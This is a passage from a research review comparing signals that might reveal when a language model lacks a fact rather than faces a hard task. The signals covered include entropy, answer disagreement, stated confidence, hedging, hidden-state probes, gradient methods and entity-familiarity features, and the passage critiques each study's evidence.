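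Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors in subjects that depend on knowledge but not in subjects that depend on reasoning, based on Phi-4's AUROC of 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics. Their other results support a weaker claim. Phi-4's entropy predicted errors less well in history and law than in physics, and Qwen 72B's predicted them fairly well in mathematics. More convincingly, the AUROC fell for all four models as questions required more reasoning, but only by 0.05 to 0.10. Entropy therefore seems to be a somewhat better guide to errors when questions require little reasoning. It is reasonable to include it in an ignorance score for short factual questions, although predicting errors is not the same as detecting missing facts.

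Very small models may behave differently. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 test settings, whether or not the answers were right. But the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table above is not much larger, and its entropy had an overall AUROC of 0.70, so size alone probably doesn't explain the near-zero values.

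### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, so differences in wording don't affect it. The formula is *H* = −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is the share of answers in each group.

In one of Mudgal's examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to choose the best ending for a passage. The right option was B, and the model's five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. These form four groups, one with two fifths of the answers and three with one fifth each. The semantic entropy is −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.529 + 1.393 = 1.92 bits. Five matching answers would give 0, and five different ones would give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Five answers can produce only seven different values, so the measure is coarse.

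The token entropy on the same question was 0.000 bits, and Mudgal takes this to mean that the model was certain of each token but not of its answer. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the samples. If a model gives the letter D a probability above 0.999, five samples should all be D more than 99% of the time. The recorded token entropy may not describe the distribution the samples came from, which is another reason to be cautious about the near-zero values.

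Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because it requires sampling several answers. Mudgal's full procedure, which also sent uncertain questions to a larger model, typically used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. When the answers are free text, deciding which ones mean the same thing takes more computation. Bao and colleagues did this by asking a model to compare the answers.

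Semantic entropy fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Gemma3-1B did this on all five of Mudgal's data sets, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and the procedure almost never sent its questions to the larger model. Semantic entropy can also be high when a model knows every fact it needs but makes a different slip in each sample.

### Disagreement across rewordings

Another way to get several answers is to change the question's wording while keeping its meaning. Bao and colleagues rewrote each problem seven times, for example by reordering the given facts, changing the notation, turning the problem into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese. Seven answers form 21 pairs, and the signal is the share of pairs that don't match:

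disagreement = 1 − (matching pairs) / 21

For example, Qwen3-8B solved one competition problem in its original form but in only two of seven other versions. On those seven, it answered E twice and A three times, and the researchers could extract no answer from the other two responses. Of the 21 possible pairs, four match (one pair of Es and three pairs of As), so the disagreement is 1 − 4/21, or 0.81.

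Missing answers never count as matches, so a formatting failure looks the same as a changed answer. The signal also doesn't show whether the answers are right. On an easy problem, Qwen3-8B answered the original version incorrectly and all seven rewordings correctly, yet the disagreement was zero.

This signal takes more work to compute than semantic entropy. It requires seven new versions of every question, a check that each version still means the same thing, and seven answers.

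### Answer length

The simplest signal is the number of tokens in the answer, which takes no extra computation. Models tend to write more when a problem takes more steps, so length should rise with processing demand. Length also depends on how wordy a model is, so raw token counts aren't comparable between models. For a question like the painter's birth year, the length of a bare answer probably won't show whether the model knows the year.

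### How closely the signals follow difficulty

In November 2026, Bao and colleagues published a direct test of whether such signals follow population difficulty. They gave eight models 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Phi, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and DeepSeek families. For each model, a problem's difficulty was the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. If the model itself were included, its own failures would raise both its uncertainty and the difficulty.

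The table gives rank correlations between each signal and difficulty, averaged over focal models. The last two columns combine both sets of problems and split them by whether the focal model solved them.

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Solved only | Missed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
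| Answer length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

The column for solved problems matters most for an ignorance score. Disagreement still rose with difficulty there, with a correlation of 0.486. A signal that only detected the focal model's errors would show no correlation on these problems, because the model made none. When a model solves a problem, it usually has the facts the problem requires, so missing knowledge can't explain much of the correlation. An ignorance score based on disagreement would therefore give high values to many hard questions that the model can answer.

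The models may have solved some of the problems by lucky guesses, since HARP is multiple choice and Bao and colleagues counted a problem as solved after a single correct answer. The problem with a disagreement of 0.81, for instance, counted as solved. But guessing probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, because the correlation was higher on E2H-AMC (0.550), where the models had to write out the answer, than on HARP (0.423).

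Answer length correlated with difficulty about as strongly as disagreement did, and more strongly on solved problems. Length doesn't measure uncertainty, so a strong correlation with difficulty is not evidence that a signal does. Both signals could depend on how much work a problem takes.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the figures for disagreement and semantic entropy come from four focal models on each set, while those for length and token entropy come from all eight. The difficulty values are also noisy. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, the two groups' difficulty rankings had a median correlation of 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP, so the signals' true correlations with difficulty on HARP are probably higher than those in the table.

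Token entropy had the weakest link to difficulty, which fits the low AUROCs that Sychev and colleagues found in mathematics for most of their models. This does not show that token entropy is a purer measure of ignorance, because random numbers would also be unrelated to difficulty. Bao and colleagues also averaged entropy over whole solutions, including routine words and formatting, so the few tokens where entropy was high may have had little effect on the result.

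They also tested Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-120b on three other kinds of task. Disagreement was positively correlated with difficulty in all nine combinations of model and task, at 0.24 to 0.48. Two of the tasks were SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and ProofWriter, whose questions come with all the necessary facts and rules. Disagreement on these two tasks can hardly come from facts missing from the models' weights, yet it still rises with difficulty.

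High uncertainty isn't a reliable sign that a stronger model will help. On a sample of E2H-AMC problems, GPT-5.4 beat the average of Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 by 46 percentage points on fairly hard problems, but by only 33 points on the hardest, where it often failed too. On the easiest problems, it did 6 points worse. Bao and colleagues therefore tried sending a stronger model only the questions with moderate disagreement, which raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.4 points over the best alternative they tested.

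### Stated confidence

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation. If the model gives its chance of being right as *q* out of 100, the uncertainty is 1 − *q*/100. Bao and colleagues asked for this number before the model solved the problem. They also asked for one of five labels, from "very sure" to "very unsure", and, separately, for a rating of the problem's difficulty from 1 to 5.

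| What the model gave | Correlation with difficulty, HARP | Correlation with difficulty, E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| A difficulty rating | 0.466 | 0.390 |
| A chance of being right | 0.386 | 0.293 |
| A confidence label | 0.291 | 0.338 |

Confidence tracked difficulty only slightly less closely than the difficulty ratings did. A model that has not yet tried a problem may have little to base its confidence on except how hard the problem looks.

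Stated confidence also tends to cluster at a few values. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave multi-step arithmetic problems to Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the models had to give a confidence score, the scores collapsed to two values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable. Such scores can't rank questions by how likely the model is to be wrong, even after rescaling.

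### Hedging as a trained policy

A model may also hedge without being asked, with phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". Detecting these phrases takes little computation and requires only the text. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how informative they are with 142 factual questions and five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Two raters sorted the answers into three levels of certainty.

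The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The three levels of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.56. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

Each question also had a version with its subject removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The information is missing from the question rather than from the model's weights, but in both cases the model has no good basis for choosing an answer. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the full ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

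Hedging is a weak signal partly because it depends on two things: how likely the model is to be right, and how likely it has to be before it commits to an answer. Training and instructions can change the second without adding or removing any facts. Kalai and colleagues show this with a simple calculation. Under the usual scoring, guessing never lowers a model's score. But suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct one earns one point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

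*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 points on average by answering. Under ordinary scoring, it would gain 0.3. The model should therefore decline under the first rule and guess under the second, even though its knowledge is the same.

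Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the threshold *t* in the instructions of existing tests so that a model can adjust its answers to it. A version of their argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes human ratings as a second source of pressure. Many models learn from these ratings, and raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

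The best evidence that hedging is partly a policy comes from changing the instructions. Kim and colleagues found that one instruction allowing "I don't know" made expressed uncertainty far more common, without any change to the weights. Comparisons between models also support this. Sadi and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super got similar shares of the full questions wrong (38.6% and 40.7%), but Gemma hedged 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron only 18%. Goel and colleagues collected 258 responses from each of four instruction-tuned models and found no hedging, although the models were wrong most of the time.

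The absence of a hedge is very weak evidence that a model holds a fact. A hedge is more informative: in the study by Sadi and colleagues, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers. A composite score could still use hedging, but it would have to account for how often the model hedges under the instructions it was given.

### The probability that an answer is true

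In P(True), a method Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model answers a question, then receives its own answer and judges whether it is true. The signal is the probability it gives to "True". This takes one extra pass through the model and gives a finer scale than confidence stated in words. But a model that has learned something false is likely to judge it true.

Chen and Varoquaux (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, adapted the idea so that the model doesn't have to answer at all. They ask whether it is capable of answering the question accurately, and compare the scores *z* that the model gives to the words "Yes" and "No":

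P(Yes) = e^*z*(Yes) / (e^*z*(Yes) + e^*z*(No))

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the same calculation works at every layer and at every token after the question. Internal Confidence is a weighted average of the results. A layer's weight is proportional to e^(−*d*²), where *d* is its distance from the last layer, and tokens get weights the same way. The last layer therefore gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it about 27%, and the others about 1% together. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, but it needs only one pass and no training.

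Chen and Varoquaux tested it on factual questions from TriviaQA and SciQ and on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The average AUROC was 0.57 for Phi-3-mini, 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5 14B. P(Yes) from the last layer and token alone gave 0.58, 0.60 and 0.60, so the averaging helped only the two larger models.

The paper that introduces Internal Confidence counts a question as within a model's knowledge if the model's most probable answer is correct. On GSM8K, that label mostly reflects whether the model can carry out the steps. One of the paper's comparison methods adds up how improbable each token of the question is under the model, so its score tends to rise with the question's length. On GSM8K, it beat Internal Confidence for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.66. A similar measure that averages over the tokens, and so doesn't grow with length, reached only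 about 0.54. Long arithmetic problems are presumably harder, so a score that rises with length can predict failure on them without measuring the model's knowledge.

### Hidden-state probes

A hidden-state probe learns which internal activity goes with a particular outcome. At a chosen layer, the model's activity is a list of a few thousand numbers, **a**. After rescaling them, a linear probe calculates

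P(outcome) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + *b*))

where the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from labelled examples. Once someone has trained the probe, using it costs very little. But it needs access to the model's internals and a set of reliable labels, and a probe can do well just by picking up what type of question the model is answering.

Goel and colleagues show how much a probe depends on the labels used to train it. They built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted errors in the earlier steps of some of the conversations, such as an answer that was too large by one or by a factor of ten. They then trained probes to tell the corrupted conversations from the clean ones.

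The probes detected planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98 in all five model set-ups. They also detected kinds of error that were not in their training data, with AUROCs above 0.91, so they had not simply learned to spot one sort of wrong number. But when they were used to predict whether a planted error would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, they performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

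The probes learned to recognise corrupted conversations, and every conversation in the failure test was corrupted, so there was no reason to expect their output to distinguish conversations that ended badly from those that didn't. This explanation fits the evidence better than Goel and colleagues' broader description of the result as a gap between what a model knows and what it says. A probe trained directly on final answers might have done better. There was also little to predict, since the models got only 23–31% of the problems right even without planted errors. The study's main lesson for ignorance scores is that a probe can be nearly perfect at the task it was trained on but uninformative about a closely related one.

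### GRADE

Most probes meant to detect missing knowledge are trained on labels of right and wrong answers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRADE* that ordinary probes pick up irrelevant features of the text, such as its length and style. Their alternative uses gradients, which show how a model's weights would have to change to reduce some measure of error. They expect questions the model can't answer to require a different pattern of changes from questions it can.

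1. The model processes the question. In each layer, a part that researchers regard as the main store of facts produces an intermediate vector **h** for every token and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*.
2. The method calculates a loss. One version uses the entropy of the next token before the model has answered. The other lets the model answer and uses the negative log-probability of that answer.
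3. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to *W*. Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors **h**, so the gradient can only point in directions that those vectors already span.
4. It estimates how many directions the gradient and the vectors **h** each use, with a measure called stable rank. In the version that runs before the answer, this is the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest one. Values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 8/4 = 2, so two directions do most of the work, although four are present.
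5. It divides the gradient's stable rank by that of the vectors **h**. This gives one ratio per layer, and a small neural network learns to predict from all the ratios whether the model can answer the question.

Using the ratio of the ranks reduces the influence of input length. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong even with a retrieved document, the rank of the hidden states had a correlation of 0.59 with input length, while the ratio had a correlation of 0.18.

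Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They sampled five or ten answers to each question and, on most data sets, labelled the question answerable if at least 80% were right and unanswerable if at most 20% were. They dropped the questions in between, which makes the test easier than it would be in practice. The table shows the AUROCs, averaged over the three models. Align-P is an earlier hidden-state probe.

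| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE, before the answer | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GRADE, after the answer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Align-P | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Summed token entropy | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

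GRADE is clearly a good predictor of failure, but that doesn't show it detects what Wang and colleagues call knowledge gaps. Its highest AUROC, 0.94, is on MATH, a set of competition problems where many failures must come from processing rather than missing knowledge. Both kinds of failure get the same label, so the method isn't trained to separate them.

The gradient is calculated from the model's own answer or its uncertainty about the next token, never from the correct answer, so it doesn't measure the distance to a missing fact. If a model confidently gives the wrong birth year for the painter, the loss in step 2 is small, just as it would be for the right year. Wang and colleagues also report that the ratio's pattern across layers clearly separates answerable from unanswerable questions, but its size does not. This makes it hard to interpret the ratio as the amount of missing knowledge.

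Comparing the two versions is more promising, because it might help to separate missing facts from processing errors. The version that runs before the answer did better on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which mostly ask for a single fact, while the version that uses the answer did better on the other four sets, which often require several steps. Testing this idea would require questions with a separate label for each cause.

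Wang and colleagues also collected 500 questions on which a model kept giving the same wrong answer. GRADE classified 72.6% of them as unanswerable, compared with 67.5% for Align-P and 32.8% for token entropy. Agreement among samples could not catch any, because the researchers had chosen the questions for their identical answers. The result suggests that internal signals can catch some errors that sampling misses. But the model got every question in this test wrong, so a detector that called everything unanswerable would have scored 100%. The figures would be more informative with the false-alarm rate on questions that the model answers correctly and just as consistently.

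## Familiarity and the approach to missing knowledge

A model's knowledge usually declines gradually from well-known subjects to obscure ones. It may hold hundreds of facts about Monet, a few about a lesser Impressionist and only the name of a painter listed in an exhibition catalogue. A score that tracks this decline could warn users before the answers become useless. The obvious candidate is *familiarity*, or how well a model recognises the subject of a question. Researchers can measure familiarity very accurately from a model's internal activity, but a model can recognise a subject without knowing the fact requested.

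### Paths towards a gap

A researcher can approach a gap in a model's knowledge by asking the same question about rarer and rarer subjects, ranked by Wikipedia page views, for example. Another way is to keep the subject and ask for more obscure facts, which fewer training documents state. Facts can also be ordered by how reliably the model produces them, from known through weakly known to unknown. Finally, a single long answer can move from well-covered claims to obscure ones. In each case, the researcher can plot the average score at each stage and see whether it rises before accuracy falls or only afterwards.

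An uncertainty score doesn't have to rise steadily as subjects become less familiar. If a model gives a painter's correct birth year in nine samples out of ten and a wrong year in the tenth, the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. If it splits its answers evenly between the right year and one wrong one, the entropy is 1 bit. But if it doesn't know the year and always answers 1850, the entropy is 0. Comparing only very famous subjects with completely unknown ones would miss the rise in the middle.

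### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for familiarity inside two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between.

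They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature's score was the share of unknown entities that activated it minus the share of known ones. For example, a feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find a feature that generalized across the four types of entity, they compared each feature's lowest score among the types and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. In Gemma 2 2B, the best unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the best known-entity feature responds to the real names.

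These features affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost all of them. Strengthening the known-entity feature made refusals slightly less common, and removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from the weights made them much less common. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. The effects were smaller in the other two models. The interventions were very strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they usually do.

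The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Attention heads move information between words, and some carry facts from the subject's name to the end of the question. Strengthening the feature made these heads draw less on the name, even for entities the model knew. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a related effect in Qwen2.5, where some neurons respond to a single entity. Reversing such a neuron's activity made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on other entities. The facts were presumably still in the rest of the weights, so a weak recognition signal can cause recall to fail as well as indicate ignorance.

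A similar mechanism helps explain when Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a circuit that leads the model to decline is on by default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates known-entity features, which switch this circuit off, while a question about an unknown person, Michael Batkin, leaves it on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

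The same thing can happen without any intervention. Anthropic found that the model sometimes recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Recognition can then switch off the default refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

The clearest evidence that familiarity and knowledge don't always occur together comes from Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which tested four Polish models called Bielik. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each of 504 athletes, cities, writers and musicians was. A third were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented.

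The main signal measures how concentrated a model's activity is just before it answers. If neuron *i* has activity *a*ᵢ, its share is

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σ *a*ⱼ²

and the concentration is Σ *p*ᵢ². Four neurons with equal shares give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.52. The idea is that a model recalls a familiar subject with strong activity in relatively few neurons, while an unfamiliar name produces more diffuse activity. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the shares and used whichever of the two measures worked better. The table shows the AUROCs for athletes, followed by the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were correct.

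| | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous or invented | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Famous or obscure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Obscure or invented | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Always correct, out of 42 famous athletes | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |

Even the smallest model's activity distinguished famous names almost perfectly, although the model gave consistently correct answers about only six of the athletes. Answers with harmless omissions counted as correct, but answers that invented major achievements did not. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added a false detail, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

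The signal was much weaker at separating obscure athletes from invented ones. Brzezinka selected the best layer for each comparison, which in the main comparison gave an average of about 0.65 even with shuffled labels. The figures for the two smallest models are therefore weak evidence that the signal separates obscure names from invented ones at all. This matters little for an ignorance score, because the models know very little about either group.

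More importantly, the signal didn't reliably separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes. Its AUROC for the largest model was 0.68, about the same as the entropy of the answer's first token achieved. A linear probe reached 0.93, but the error group had only nine athletes, and the probes did much worse in several other comparisons.

Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy predicts correctness better than concentration does, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87. But those figures come from all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, while the poor results for concentration come only from the 42 famous ones. Semantic entropy could do well on the larger set just by separating familiar athletes from unfamiliar ones, so the figures don't show that it would detect the false championship.

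The Bielik models also rarely acted on their familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts, declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and seven of the famous ones. The prompts didn't prevent refusals, so the difference probably comes from training.

Fame doesn't explain which false details a model produces either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that required choosing between candidate scientists. If models preferred famous names, they should have made more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but they made fewer. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2% in one GPT setting and from 34.2% to 17.4% in one Claude setting. The paper attributes this to models relying on associations between particular people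 and particular institutions, awards or fields. A signal of missing knowledge would then have to depend on the combination of subject and fact, not just the subject.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares Phi-2's activity for real inventors and for made-up ones whose names have the same number of tokens, then translates the differences into words. For Tesla, the words referred to alternating current, while for a made-up name they were only fragments of names. This method comes closer to measuring knowledge than a general familiarity feature does, but a model that associates Tesla with alternating current may not know his birth year.

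### Fame and knowledge of the fact

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the effects of fame and knowledge on stated confidence. The 200 questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions that records each subject's Wikipedia page views. Half were about the most viewed subjects and half about the least viewed. Eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a document with a false answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

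Across all the questions, confidence had a rank correlation of 0.305 with fame. Among the obscure subjects, which Jeripity Venkata calls the low-certainty group, the correlation was −0.005. The overall correlation comes from the difference between the two groups, because models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. A model that always gave these ratings would show a strong overall correlation without distinguishing between any two obscure subjects.

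The model's confidence was weakly linked to its knowledge of the specific fact and had no detectable link to fame. Within the obscure group, confidence had a correlation of 0.134 with whether the model had answered the question correctly before seeing the false document, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The obscure subjects were all near the bottom of the popularity scale, and such small differences in fame can weaken its correlation with confidence. In one of the three test conditions, models had to answer only from the document, so their ratings expressed confidence in the document rather than in their own knowledge. The correlations seem to include those ratings. If so, 0.134 probably understates how well confidence tracks knowledge.

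The balance between fame and knowledge also varied across models. These correlations cover both groups of subjects, with extended reasoning switched off for Claude and Gemini.

| | Confidence and fame | Confidence and knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |

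Models generally know more facts about famous subjects, so part of the second column may also reflect fame. But in 46% of the cases where models accepted a false answer about a famous subject, despite instructions to use their own knowledge, they hadn't known the right answer in the first place.

### Names that don't exist

Testing a model on invented names avoids having to prove that it lacks a fact, because there are no facts to know. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, made up 200 names of bacteria in four sets of 50. The least realistic set paired English words, such as "Crimson Horizon". Another paired Latin words, a third paired a real genus with an invented species ("Escherichia phantasmus"), and the last paired an invented genus with a real species ("Pseudobacterium coli").

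They asked 57 models how much they knew about each one. All three versions of the question let a model claim limited, intermediate or extensive knowledge, and two also let it answer "NA". A refusal or "NA" earned three points, limited knowledge two, intermediate one and extensive none. A model that always picked the most modest option available would average 2.67 points rather than three, because the first version has no "NA" option.

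The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of their answers, and the weakest in about 65%. With claims of limited knowledge included, the range was 0.5% to 92%. Some claims of limited knowledge are reasonable, since a model that has never seen "Escherichia phantasmus" may still know a lot about *Escherichia*. The totals combine all four sets, so they don't show how realistic a name has to be before it misleads a model. The test also measures only what models claim to know, and a model that claims limited knowledge might still invent details if asked.

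Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, let models answer freely. They recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones and excluded any that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.6 trillion tokens of text. Six widely used open models neither declined nor expressed doubt 16.2% of the time when asked whether one of these names or terms existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Models seem more likely to invent an answer when the question assumes its subject exists, although their knowledge is the same in both cases.

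They also propose using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.777, compared with 0.306 for invented and common concepts. Because the correlation is across these combinations rather than individual concepts, it shows that models and question types with high abstention rates for invented concepts also tend to have high rates for rare ones. The two rates could still be very different.

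The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that models tested by Fan and colleagues abstained more often on invented entities than on niche topics such as rarely cited research papers. The researchers suggest that the training data contains fragments about niche topics, enough to trigger an answer but not a correct one. This fits Anthropic's account, in which familiar names switch off the default refusal. However, Gemma 4 12B declined slightly more often for obscure Polish athletes than for invented ones, so the effect may depend on the model and the topic. Still, a score that works on invented names may fail on partly familiar subjects, where a warning would be more useful.

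### Training-data density

Training-data density is how much of the training text covers a subject or fact. Low density is plausibly linked to ignorance, since a model has fewer chances to learn facts that rarely appear in the text. For instance, Kalai and colleagues' prediction about birthdays depends on how many birthdays appear exactly once.

Jung and Gonen counted exact matches for each concept in Dolma, and classed a concept as rare if it had at most 15 and common if it had at least 500. OLMo-7B, one of the models they used, was trained on Dolma, so the counts describe that model's training data directly but are estimates for the other models.

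Counting names measures familiarity better than it measures knowledge of a fact. If a painter's name appears in 500 documents but only one gives the birth year, the relevant count for a question about the birth year is one. Even counting the documents that state the fact would not measure ignorance directly, because the count would be the same for a large model that learned the fact and a small model that was trained on the same text but didn't learn it.

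Companies rarely publish their training data, so users have to estimate indirectly how much of it covers a given topic. Münch and colleagues compare models' claimed knowledge of real bacteria with the number of Google results for each species. These counts reflect the current web rather than the training data, and again they mostly measure how often a name appears.

A user can also test the model by turning web search off and asking an easy question on the same topic, one whose answer is simple to check. If the model declines to answer, the user treats the topic as poorly covered and doesn't rely on the model for it. If the model answers, the user turns search on, asks the harder question several times in separate conversations, and trusts the answer more if the replies agree.

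The first step works only with models that sometimes decline to answer. The Bielik models would pass it for almost any topic, including invented athletes. Checking whether the easy answer is right would help, but it would still test knowledge of a different fact. When search is on, the replies may agree because of the pages the model finds, so their agreement is little evidence of what is in the weights.

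### Following a score through a long answer

A single score for a long answer can hide where the model's knowledge runs out. If seven claims in a biography have ignorance scores of 0.1 and the eighth has 0.9, the average is 0.2, the same as if all eight scored 0.2. Scoring each claim separately would show the difference.

An answer that admits ignorance can still make false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that their test counted as abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of the 23 contained something false or non-existent. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then falsely claimed that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane.

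Familiarity can help find invented names in longer texts. Brzezinka cites work by Obeso and colleagues (2025) that uses a familiarity signal to detect them as the model writes. But a signal for names would probably miss a false claim that Lewandowski won a world championship, because every name in it is familiar.

A score that rises near the end of an answer is also hard to interpret, because the later claims may be more obscure or the model may be building on its earlier mistakes, as the models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task did. A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking about each claim in a new conversation, or by having the model cover the claims in a different order. If the obscure claims score high wherever they appear, their position can't explain the scores.

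### When familiarity is a useful warning

Low familiarity is a good reason to search for information before answering. On Brzezinka's athletes, a perfect familiarity check would trigger a search for all 84 obscure and invented names, about which the models have almost no information. The check would take little compute, because the signal is available before the model writes anything. It would occasionally trigger a needless search, since models have learned some facts about obscure subjects.

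High familiarity is much less reassuring. The same check would accept all 42 famous athletes, but the smallest model gave at least one wrong answer about 36 of them, and the largest did so for nine. How much a user can rely on familiarity therefore depends on how much knowledge the model has about familiar subjects, which the familiarity signal doesn't measure.

Familiarity may be more useful when combined with other signals, because it should depend less on processing demand than entropy or disagreement does. If someone asks what day of the week Napoleon was born on, a model may give inconsistent answers because the calendar calculation is hard, but it will still recognise Napoleon. The same inconsistency with an unfamiliar name would more strongly suggest that the model lacks the fact. These studies didn't vary processing demand, so this advantage is still a prediction. Another useful test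 would be to teach a model one new fact about a person it already recognises and see whether the familiarity signal changes for that fact alone.

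## Separating the sources of a model's uncertainty

One way to tell a missing fact from a hard task is to split a model's uncertainty by cause and keep only the part that comes from missing knowledge. Statisticians already have a division that seems to do this, between *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from real variety in the answers. More information can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

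The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, whose flips no amount of training data would help a model predict with better than 50% accuracy. The painter's birth year is the opposite case, because it has one right answer that anyone with the exhibition catalogue can look up.

### Disagreement within and between models

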